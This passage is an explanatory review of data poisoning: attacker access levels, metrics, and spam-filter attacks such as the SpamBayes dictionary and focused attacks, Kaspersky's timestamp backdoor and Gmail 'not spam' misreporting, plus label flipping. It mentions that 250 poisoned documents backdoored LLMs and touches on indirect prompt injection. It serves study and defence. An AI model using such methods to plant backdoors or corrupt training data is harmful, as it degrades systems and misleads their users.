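# Data poisoning through user-generated inputs: how attackers with limited access corrupt AI training

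## What poisoning is and what an attacker can reach

Data poisoning is tampering with the data or the process that trains a machine-learning model so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, because developers build models from material that other people supply, such as emails, ratings, web pages and software libraries. Anyone who supplies some of this material has a small influence on what the model learns.

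Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That attack misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. They also list cases from outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through conversation, and Microsoft took it down within a day of its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift what Gmail's spam filter learned. Vassilev and colleagues still regard poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they document all involve systems that kept learning from new input after release.

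Researchers disagree about what counts as poisoning. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) examined 65 papers and found that some researchers mean only altered training data, while others include attackers who alter the training procedure and give the victim a finished, corrupted model. Fendley and colleagues call the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. The broader definition, which includes tampering with the training process, fits the question of access better because an attacker who cannot reach the data may still reach the code.

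### How a model learns from examples

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, together with a rule for turning an input into an output. In supervised learning the developer gathers examples, each of which pairs an input with a label: an email with the word "spam", or a photograph with the words "stop sign". A loss function turns each of the model's guesses into a number that is higher the worse the guess. Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest total loss. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the search like this:

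$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\,\rho(f)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $f(x)$ the model's prediction and $\ell$ the loss. The last term is regularisation, a penalty $\rho$ on complicated models that makes them less likely to memorise the training set. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that a person or a tuning program has to choose because training does not learn it.

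Neural networks have too many parameters to solve this all at once, so training proceeds in small steps. The software takes a batch of examples, computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch (the gradient), and moves every parameter a little that way. Another hyperparameter, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A poisoned example, one that the attacker added or altered, enters this calculation exactly as a clean one does, because the formula doesn't take into account who wrote it.

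The formula also shows what an attacker might reach. An attacker may control $x$ alone, $y$ alone, or whole pairs. Controlling some of the examples can break what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on come from the same distribution. An attacker with access to the code may change the loss $\ell$, $\lambda$, or the order of the batches, which alters how the model learns from the data without changing the data.

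Language models go through several rounds of training. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, mostly text from the web. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The correct answer is whatever token comes next in the text, so whoever writes a page supplies both the input and the correct answer. Fine-tuning follows, on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often answers that people wrote for the model to imitate. In preference tuning, people compare answers and say which is better. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

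The rounds use very different amounts of data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, and describe the later sets as small and high-quality. One person's contribution is thus a much larger share of the later sets than of the first. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, treat each of these stages as a separate point of entry.

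### Attacks that leave training alone

Many attacks on AI systems happen after training. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. In prompt injection, someone writes text that a language model follows as an instruction, which works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The text may also be in a document that the system looks up while answering, as in retrieval-augmented generation. Vassilev and colleagues call injection through such a document indirect prompt injection, and they call the access it requires resource control.

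These differ from poisoning in what happens after the attacker's text is deleted. If a company deletes a tampered document from the collection its chatbot searches, the chatbot's next answer no longer draws on it. But if the company has already trained a model on the document, deleting it changes nothing until someone retrains or repairs the model.

The same web page can reach a model both in use and in training, though. A chatbot with search may read it today, and a crawler may collect it for next year's pretraining. A message to a chatbot can also do both if the provider trains on conversations. The page or message becomes poisoning when a developer later decides to train on it, and the attacker usually cannot see that decision.

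### What attackers want

Attackers mostly have one of three goals, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a model that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to misread signs in general, making it unreliable. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants it to misread certain signs, perhaps a single one, and read the rest normally. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants it to misread signs that carry a trigger, which is a signal the attacker has chosen. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) gives the example of a yellow sticky note. The model reads an ordinary stop sign correctly but reads one with the note on it as a speed limit of 100.

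Attacks with these goals differ in how easily a developer notices them. Berghoff and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) note that an availability attack lowers accuracy and so shows up in routine testing. If an attack degrades the model only on stop signs, a developer who checks only average accuracy may miss it, because stop signs are a small part of the test set. A backdoor is even harder to find because natural test data almost never contain the trigger. But a backdoor also requires someone to present the trigger to the finished model, so Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. That seems slightly too strict for language models, where an attacker can pick a trigger that ordinary users will type anyway, such as a politician's name.

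The list of goals is not settled. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer rather than less accurate. In 2022 they knew of no poisoning attack on privacy, but Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned examples helped an attacker infer facts about the rest of the training set.

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Barreno and colleagues, who worked it out with spam filters such as SpamBayes in mind. They sort attacks along three axes:

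- Influence: a causative attack changes training, while an exploratory attack only exploits mistakes that the finished model already makes.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful input past the filter, while an availability attack makes the filter block harmless input.
- Specificity: an attack may aim at one particular input or at a broad class of them, with a continuous range in between.

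The axes are independent, so they give eight classes of attack. Four of these are causative, which makes them poisoning attacks. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer might send innocent-looking mail containing the words of a future advertisement, so that the filter learns to let the advertisement through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer might pack spam with everyday words, so that the filter starts to block normal mail.

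Later authors used the same terms with different meanings. Barreno and colleagues (2010) use "availability" for attacks that cause false positives, which are harmless messages that a filter wrongly blocks. For Vassilev and colleagues (2025), availability poisoning means indiscriminate damage across all inputs, while targeted and backdoor attacks count as integrity violations. An attack that let every kind of spam through would be an integrity attack in the 2010 scheme but could well count as an availability attack in the 2025 one.

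### Five levels of access

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states that, in general, the strength and strategy of a poisoning attack vary with the attacker's access. Five levels of access cover most cases. The last includes augmentation, in which developers make extra training examples by transforming or rewriting existing ones.

| What the attacker can do | Everyday case | Who holds that access |
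|---|---|---|
| Write inputs that others label | Sending an email that a spam filter later learns from | Anyone with an email account |
| Give labels or ratings | Pressing "report spam", or the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer | Any user with an account; paid raters |
| Supply whole examples | Writing a question and its ideal answer for a fine-tuning set | Crowdworkers, contractors, volunteers on open datasets |
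| Place content in scraped corpora | Publishing a web page that a crawler collects | Anyone who can publish online or buy a web domain |
| Alter augmentation, data order, loss code or hyperparameters | Releasing an update to a library that training code loads | Library maintainers, cloud training providers, the developer's own staff, intruders |

An attacker who can only submit inputs doesn't control how they are labeled, a restriction Vassilev and colleagues call the label limit. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods assign the label. The attacker then has to work with labels that look correct, which makes the attack clean-label. This limit doesn't always stop an attacker. In one incident on the file-scanning service VirusTotal, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples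 from one ransomware family, and the service came to misclassify that family.

Raters choose the label but have little say over the input, since the email or the chatbot's answer already exists when they judge it. In classification, the corresponding attack is label flipping, where the attacker changes labels but not inputs. An attacker who supplies whole examples controls both the input and the label. For example, Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who submitted pictures of wheeled ovens under an antisemitic caption to corrupt Google's image search.

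For language models, this third kind of access exists because developers need more written examples than their own staff can produce. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how organisations collect instructions and answers from crowdworkers and open-source communities, and struggle to vet them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this less than they have studied tampering with the public web.

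A web publisher also writes both input and answer, without being invited to contribute, but cannot be sure that a crawler will collect the page or that the developer's filters will keep it. Another restriction applies to every attacker up to this level. As *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) observes, an attacker who has not breached the developer's database can normally add data but cannot change what is already there. People who own some of the source material, such as the buyer of a lapsed domain that a dataset still links to, are a partial exception. Fendley and colleagues describe poisoning by removal, which deletes content or whole examples, as understudied.

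At the last level, an attacker targets the training process itself and can corrupt a model while every item in the original dataset stays clean. Berghoff and colleagues assume that this attacker has full access to the developer's computer systems. Vassilev and colleagues consider a wider range of attackers, since training code often relies on open-source libraries and on a random number generator that somebody else wrote. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who hands over the data and outsources the entire training run. The customer can only test the model that comes back, so a malicious trainer has to keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs high.

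The order of the levels reflects how much of training the attacker controls, but it is a poor guide to how hard the access is to get. Publishing a web page takes minutes, while becoming a paid rater may take an application and a test. Millions of people can press a rating button and only a handful can alter the loss code, so defences that make sense against the first group, such as limits on each account, are of little use against the second.

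Access is one part of a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Attackers in the literature range from white-box, who know the data, the architecture and the settings, to black-box, who know almost nothing beyond what any user can see. Many laboratory attacks assume a good deal of knowledge. Fendley and colleagues observe that papers on data poisoning often assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the attacker test the attack in advance. An attacker without that knowledge can train a stand-in model on similar data and craft poisoned examples against it, but those examples may not work on the victim's model. White-box results are best read as a worst case. They are useful for testing defences, but are weaker evidence of what a stranger with an email account could do.

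### How official taxonomies divide the same ground

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues), which is voluntary guidance, treats predictive AI (models that classify or forecast) separately from generative AI. For predictive systems, it lists six attacker capabilities, which are control of the training data, model, test data and source code, query access, and a limit on control of training labels. It divides poisoning of these systems into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. For generative systems, it classes data poisoning and model poisoning as supply-chain attacks and lists only four capabilities, which are control of training data, query access, control of resources read at run time, and control of the model. This second list omits source code control, although AI inherits the weaknesses of the third-party software it depends on, according to the same chapter.

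Berghoff and colleagues follow a system through its life, from planning through data acquisition, training and evaluation to operation. They place poisoned datasets under data acquisition, and changed hyperparameters and directly edited weights under training. Their paper is research by BSI staff, not a BSI standard, but the agency's own study page, *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), uses a compatible, coarser division into evasion attacks, poisoning and backdoor attacks, and privacy attacks.

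Both schemes are too coarse to distinguish well between kinds of contributors. NIST's "training data control" covers a stranger sending an email, a contractor writing fine-tuning answers and the buyer of a lapsed domain. Only the label limit separates some of these cases. Neither scheme has a category for someone who can only rate a chatbot's answers.

### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe how much the attacker put in. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples in training. The poison rate is their share of the whole, which Fendley and colleagues write as

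$$PR = \frac{|D_{\text{poison}}^{\text{train}}|}{|D^{\text{train}}|}$$

For text, the poison rate depends on whether it is measured by example or by token. Suppose a set holds 990 clean examples of 100 tokens each and 10 poisoned ones of 1,000 tokens each. The poison rate is 1% by example and about 9% by token. Attacks on the training process may involve no poisoned examples. Fendley and colleagues suggest using the share of poisoned training steps in such cases, but acknowledge that this will not always work.

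Two more numbers measure the result of an attack. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model classifies 180 of 200 pictures with the sticky note as speed limit signs, the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Neither number is much use alone. For example, a model that classifies every sign as a speed limit has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is too low for anyone to deploy it.

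Both measures are less precise for language models, because there is rarely one correct output. Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that did not switch. A model could score perfectly on that measure and still have become worse at everything else. They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger, to check that only the exact trigger activated the backdoor. Other researchers grade each output between 0 and 1, for example on toxicity, and average the grades. A success rate of 40% could then mean that two outputs in five were as toxic as possible and the rest not toxic, or that all of them were moderately toxic.

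The same attack can look very different depending on whether it is measured by the number of poisoned documents or by their share of the training data. Suppose an attacker contributes 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total, and the developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters is then trained on 12 billion tokens, of which 0.0035% are poisoned. For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, the rate falls to 0.00016%, although the attacker has done the same work. Some earlier experiments instead fixed the rate at 0.1%. At that rate, the attacker needs about 7,100 such documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one, which makes large models look much safer.

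A toy version of the training formula shows that either number could be the one that matters. Consider a single weight $w$, attached to a word that no clean example contains. The attacker adds $k$ examples consisting of that word alone, each with the label 1, and the model's guess for them is $w$. With a squared loss and a regularisation cost of $w^2$, the only terms that involve $w$ are

$$k(1-w)^2 + \lambda w^2,$$

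and the minimum lies at $w = k/(k+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 10, ten poisoned examples bring the weight to 0.5 and a hundred bring it to 0.91, however many clean examples there are. The clean data never mention the word and so never push back. But if the developer averages the loss over all $N$ examples instead of adding it up, $k$ gives way to $k/N$ in the formula, and the rate decides.

Neural networks are too complicated for this kind of algebra to give the answer, so researchers have to run experiments. In those by Souly and colleagues, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, and 250 were enough at every model size tested.

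## Spam filters: sending messages and misreporting them

Almost anyone can put data into a spam filter by sending an email, and the older filters use arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand. SpamBayes, a free program downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, is one of the best documented. That year Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who can only send emails could make SpamBayes useless. They considered an organisation that runs one copy of the filter for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail it has received.

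### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes learns from emails already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, which people in this field call ham. It splits each email into tokens, mostly words, and counts how many emails contain each one. A word that appears fifty times in one email still counts once. Suppose the training set holds $N_S$ spam and $N_H$ ham emails, of which $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ contain the word $w$. The raw spam score of the word is

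$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

The filter scores each word by comparing the share of spam that contains it with the share of legitimate email (ham) that does. A word found only in ham scores 0, and a word found only in spam scores 1.

Take a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and a rare word such as a supplier's name, which occurs in 10 ham emails and 1 spam. Its raw score is 1/11, or about 0.09. An attacker now sends 100 emails that contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. There are then 5,100 spam emails, 101 of them with the word, and the score becomes

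$$\frac{101/5100}{101/5100 + 10/5000} \approx 0.91$$

A common word that occurs in 500 ham emails and 50 spam also starts at 0.09. The same 100 attack emails raise it only to 0.23. The attacker needs about 10 emails to push the rare word past 0.5 and about 500 for the common one. The number of ham emails that contain a word protects it much more than the size of the mailbox does.

SpamBayes then smooths the raw score, so that a word seen once or twice doesn't get an extreme value:

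$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training emails with the word, $x$ is the score that the filter assumes for an unknown word, and $s$ sets how much weight that assumption gets. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, a word that the filter has never seen goes from 0.5 to 0.75 after a single attack email. So smoothing softens the effect of one email, but it does little against a hundred:

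| Word | Ham emails with it | Spam emails with it | Smoothed score before | Smoothed score after 100 attack emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, in the attack | 10 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.905 |
| Common, in the attack | 500 | 50 | 0.092 | 0.228 |
| Never seen, in the attack | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| Rare, not in the attack | 10 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.124 |

To judge a whole email $E$, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

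$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w} \log f(w)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ chosen words, and $\chi^2_{2n}(z)$ is the probability that a chi-square variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom is at most $z$. Replacing $f(w)$ with $1 - f(w)$ in the formula for $H(E)$ gives $S(E)$. If the words mostly have low scores, $H$ is near 0 and $S$ is near 1, so $I$ is near 0. If they mostly have high scores, $H$ is near 1 and $S$ is near 0, so $I$ is near 1. By default, SpamBayes labels an email ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

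Suppose a legitimate email has ten words that count toward its score, five like the rare word above and five like the common one. Before the attack, its $I$ is below 0.001, which is clearly ham. If the 100 attack emails contained all ten words, $H$ is about 0.73 and $S$ about 0.16, which makes $I$ about 0.78, so the filter marks the email "unsure". If all ten words had been rare, $I$ would be above 0.99 and the email would go to the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues treat "unsure" as nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate email, because the user has to either search another folder for it or read through everything the filter could not decide on.

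### Attacks by people who can only send mail

Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write the body of an email but not its headers, and they assume that the filter always trains on attack emails as spam. This assumption is realistic because the attack emails are spam, and users who report them honestly give them the label the attack requires. It also explains why their attacks make the filter block good mail. An attacker trying to get advertisements through would want attack emails labelled as ham (legitimate mail), and Nelson and colleagues expect that such attacks could be more powerful. A spammer can still benefit from the blocking, because someone who keeps losing real messages may switch the filter off and then see all the spam.

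In a dictionary attack, the attacker knows only the victim's language and sends emails containing as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried one version with the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary and another with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails from a public collection based on emails from the energy company Enron. With 101 attack emails added, 1% of the total, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate emails. The Aspell version did less damage, but the researchers judged that either attack at this level would make the filter useless to most users.

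The 1% figure counts messages, and the researchers note that their attack emails were very long. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, and the Aspell version 7 times. With half as many emails, or 1% of the messages, the attack still supplied about three-quarters of all tokens. SpamBayes counts emails rather than tokens, so the length doesn't weaken the attack, but it would make the emails easy to spot. Nelson and colleagues say that attackers could adapt to a check on size or word frequencies, but they don't examine such checks or how attackers would respond.

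In a focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep competing bids from a customer sends the customer spam containing the names of rival firms, their products and their employees. Such names are often rare words, whose spam scores are the easiest to change. For each of 20 target emails, the researchers simulated an attacker who guesses each word correctly with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. (The clean mailbox held 5,000 emails, of which 300 is 6%. The paper gives 16%, so the true number of attack emails in the first test may have been higher.) Wrong guesses do little to weaken the attack because the spam scores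 of words left out of it fall very little, as the last row of the table shows.

Before this, people who built filters disagreed about whether "Bayesian poisoning" worked. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) noted that two companies selling other kinds of filter claimed that it did, while two makers of Bayesian filters claimed that it didn't. Much of that argument was about padding spam with innocent words to get it through, which is mostly evasion and can succeed without changing the filter. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz instead trained a filter to block wanted mail. They targeted the emails that the online voting system Helios sends to voters, who need them to log in and vote. They wrote 50 attack emails of 115 words each, alternating words from the Helios templates with words from ordinary spam, and trained the filter Bogofilter on them one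 at a time. In some cases, fewer than 50 were enough to give a genuine election email a spam probability above Bogofilter's threshold of 99%, even after Bogofilter had been trained on the full Enron collection. The attack emails were as short as real ones, so this attack doesn't need the long emails that the dictionary attack did.

Jonker and colleagues assumed that the victim marks every attack email as spam. Bogofilter can also be set to train on its own classifications, in which case nobody needs to mark anything. The researchers did not run the test on Gmail because its users share a filter, and they feared that even a crude experiment could train it to block real election emails for other people.

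SpamBayes is unusually easy to attack well. The score of one word does not affect the score of another, and the verdict never moves towards ham when a word's score goes up, so adding words to an attack email never hurts the attacker. Other filters give no such guarantee. Logistic regression, for instance, fits the weights of all its words together. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write the attacker's problem as

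$$\max_{x^p}\; \mathcal{L}(D^{tr}, \hat\beta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathcal{L}(D^{tr} \cup D^{p}, \beta) + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The attacker chooses the inputs $x^p$ of a fixed number of poisoned examples $D^p$, whose labels are set in advance, to make the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean data $D^{tr}$ as large as possible. The weights $\hat\beta$ come from training, so the attacker has to solve the developer's training problem as part of their own. Costa and colleagues found attacks that made the model worse on most of eight datasets, but had difficulty proving that any attack was the worst possible. The damage measured in such an experiment is therefore a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

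### Defences, and where they fail

Nelson and colleagues propose two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter trains on it. The defender draws a training set of 20 emails and a validation set of 50, trains once with the suspect email and once without it, and compares the mistakes on the validation set. The defender repeats this with five random draws and discards the email if it adds too many mistakes on average. In tests, every dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of roughly 25 in the validation set, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values rejected every dictionary email and no ordinary spam.

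RONI fails against the focused attack because that attack targets an email that has not arrived yet. The validation set contains nothing like that email, so the attack email looks no worse than other spam. The test of RONI was also small, using 120 ordinary spam emails and seven variants of the dictionary attack. RONI still appealed to people who used the filter. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested implementing RONI against the less targeted attack, and Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something like it by instinct when he trained a filter by hand.

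The second defence leaves the poisoned emails in and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so the order of the scores may survive even when the fixed limits of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer make sense. The defender trains on half the data, scores the other half, and picks new limits from the result. For a candidate limit $t$, the rule looks at

$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)}$$

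where $N_{S,<}(t)$ is the number of spam emails that score below $t$ and $N_{H,>}(t)$ the number of ham emails that score above it. These are the two kinds of mistake that a single cut at $t$ would make, and $g$ is the share of them that are missed spam. The lower limit goes where $g$ is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95 (or 0.10 and 0.90). With these limits the filter never labelled ham as spam under the dictionary attack, and only a moderate amount of ham became "unsure". But almost all the spam became "unsure" too, even when attack emails were just 1% of the mailbox. The user would get the legitimate mail back and would again have to sort the spam by hand.

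*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a later defence that tries to separate attack emails from other spam. Its naive Bayes filter can split the spam class into two groups, each with its own word frequencies. Attack emails full of ham words ended up almost entirely in the second group, so the word frequencies for ordinary spam barely changed. Accuracy stayed around 90% with up to 100,000 attack emails, while a standard naive Bayes filter's accuracy dropped quickly beyond 20,000. The defence is less certain to help against a focused attack, because a few dozen emails that look partly like ordinary spam may not form a group of their own.

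### Getting the filter to apply the label

An attacker who cannot choose a message's training label can sometimes cause the system to assign the label they want. The security company Kaspersky tested this on DeepQuarantine, a neural network in its own email product, and described the results in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*. DeepQuarantine temporarily holds back suspicious emails so that the rest of the system has time to write new rules and rescan the emails. Its only inputs are the order of the technical headers, the message's identifier and the name of the program that sent it. Its training labels come automatically from the verdicts of Kaspersky's main spam engine.

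The attacker in the test wants a rival company's emails to end up in quarantine. They send Kaspersky's customers emails with headers that imitate the rival's, and put known phishing links or blatant advertising in the body. The main engine labels these emails as spam based on the body. DeepQuarantine then trains on the headers and that label, but not on the body. The attacker can therefore nearly control the label just by sending mail.

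Kaspersky's researchers mixed such headers into their data at rates from 0.1% to 10%. Once the poison rate passed 5%, the model strongly tended to quarantine the rival's real emails. The training data contained more than 100 million emails, so an attacker would have to send over 5 million, which Kaspersky thinks its monitoring would probably detect.

A backdoor needed much less poisoned data. Some email programs write the time into the message identifier, so the researchers gave the poisoned headers a timestamp matching the new model's release date. Poisoning 0.1% of the training set, or about 100,000 emails out of 100 million, was then enough to make the model treat the rival's emails as suspicious. An attacker usually has to present a backdoor's trigger later, but here the rival's own emails carry it as soon as the date arrives. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack was less selective, because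 the model relied mainly on the timestamp and also quarantined more mail from other companies whose identifiers began with a timestamp.

The standard checks missed both attacks because precision (the share of messages flagged as spam that really are spam) and recall (the share of all spam that the model catches) barely changed. One likely reason is that the test data came from the same stream as the training data and contained the same proportion of poisoned headers, also labelled as spam. A model that had learned to associate those headers with spam was therefore scored as correct when it flagged them.

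Kaspersky had more success comparing the old and new models on legitimate mail. The researchers measured the distance between the two models' score distributions with the Wasserstein metric, which is roughly the least amount of moving needed to turn one distribution into the other. They compared that distance with the differences between models trained on clean data from different periods. This caught the attacks that took effect at release, but it missed a version with timestamps a year in the future because no email in the test data carried the trigger yet. Running the new model on a small group of customers first would miss it for the same reason, so Securelist recommends auditing the data for possible triggers.

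### Reporting spam as legitimate

Webmail users can supply the label directly by pressing "not spam" on a message in the junk folder. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers consider misreporting worth the effort, but it doesn't show how well misreporting works, since Bursztein doesn't give the number of false reports or say how much spam got through because of them.

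He does describe three defenses that Google recommends. The first is to cap or discount what any single user adds to the training data. The second is to run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before release and compare their results. The third is to keep a "golden" dataset of selected attacks and normal messages, which a new classifier must classify correctly before it goes live. Gmail also combines a reputation system, a linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other methods, so false reports that shift one of them may not be enough to change how a message is classified. Kaspersky's test suggests a weakness in the golden dataset, which can go out of date as mail changes and cannot reveal a trigger that it doesn't contain.

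An earlier case shows in more detail how such a scheme might succeed, although the details are only allegations. Writing for Microsoft, Scarrow (2010) described in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* a lawsuit in which the company accused a group of spammers of opening millions of Hotmail accounts and hiring people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the complaint alleged that up to 200,000 messages a day were moved from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly contacted Microsoft and cited these statistics as proof that people wanted the messages, and Microsoft unblocked them. If this is true, the false reports worked at least partly by persuading an employee, which a more robust learning algorithm would not have prevented.

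Spammers can also use other people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found bots using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. They call this vote gaming, and it lets the spammer's servers send for longer before the provider blocks them. Their detection method, which groups accounts that behave alike, flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. A cap on each account is less effective against an attacker with that many accounts, because each one can stay below it.

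Users can also falsely report legitimate mail as spam. According to Google's *Gmail Program Policies*, each time users mark a sender's emails as spam, that sender's later messages become more likely to be classified as spam. A group could abuse this to get a competitor's mail blocked. Bursztein calls the general tactic feedback weaponisation, and advises developers always to check whether reports are authentic before imposing a penalty.

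More recently, misreporting has become a commercial service called email warm-up. The customer connects an account to a network of others, which open its messages, reply to some, and mark them "not spam" if they land in the junk folder. The aim is to give the sender a good reputation before a mass mailing. This is poisoning only to the extent that the provider's filter learns from those signals, and outsiders can't see whether it does. GMass, whose network had more than 80,000 accounts at any given time, closed its warm-up service on 31 January 2023 after Google threatened to cut off its access to Gmail's programming interface. It is uncertain whether warm-up worked reliably. While the service was running, its developer told customers that some accounts had ended up with a larger share of their mail in spam than before they joined, though he could not tell whether the warm-up was the cause.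 In 2026 Mailwarm was still advertising a network of more than 50,000 inboxes that remove a customer's messages from spam folders.

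## False labels and altered examples in classifiers

A user who marks spam as "not spam" adds a wrong label to the training set. Most training sets already contain wrong labels, because people who label data get tired or misread things, and these errors usually do little harm to the model. An attacker who chooses which labels are wrong can do more damage with far fewer of them.

### Random errors and chosen ones

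A training set might contain 1,000 photographs of road signs, each labelled "stop" or "speed limit", with 30 showing an old, faded kind of stop sign. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, about 200 labels will be wrong, including about 6 of the 30 on faded signs. The chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones among the faded signs is less than 1 in 10,000. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of sign will almost certainly still get the faded ones right.

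Now suppose an attacker flips 20 labels, all on faded signs. Twenty of the 30 faded signs are now labeled "speed limit" and 10 are labeled "stop", so the model learns the wrong answer for the whole group. The attacker changed 2% of the labels, a tenth as many as the random errors did. If faded signs are also 3% of the test set, accuracy falls only from 100% to 97%.

The example assumes a model flexible enough to treat faded signs separately. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) summarises the theory for random label errors that fall evenly on all classes. These errors leave the best possible classifier unchanged, so a flexible model with enough data can still find it. But even a low rate of such errors can make a simple linear model little better than guessing.

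In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much label noise classifiers tolerate by adding more and more randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one. About 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten randomly labelled images for every clean one.

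This robustness depends on having enough clean data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when random labels outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 when the ratio was 50 to 1. It also depends on the right label staying the most common one. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the errors on particular wrong classes, accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. The attacker in the road sign example makes a wrong label more common than the right one for one small group. Rolnick and colleagues assumed that nobody was choosing the errors, so their results are not evidence that networks can withstand an attacker.

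### A limit on what any learner can guarantee

There is a mathematical limit on how much deliberate corruption a learning method can tolerate. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an attacker who controls a fixed share of the examples, knows the correct rule and has unlimited computing power. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $e$ if the attacker's share $\beta$ satisfies

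$$\beta \ge \frac{e}{1+e}$$

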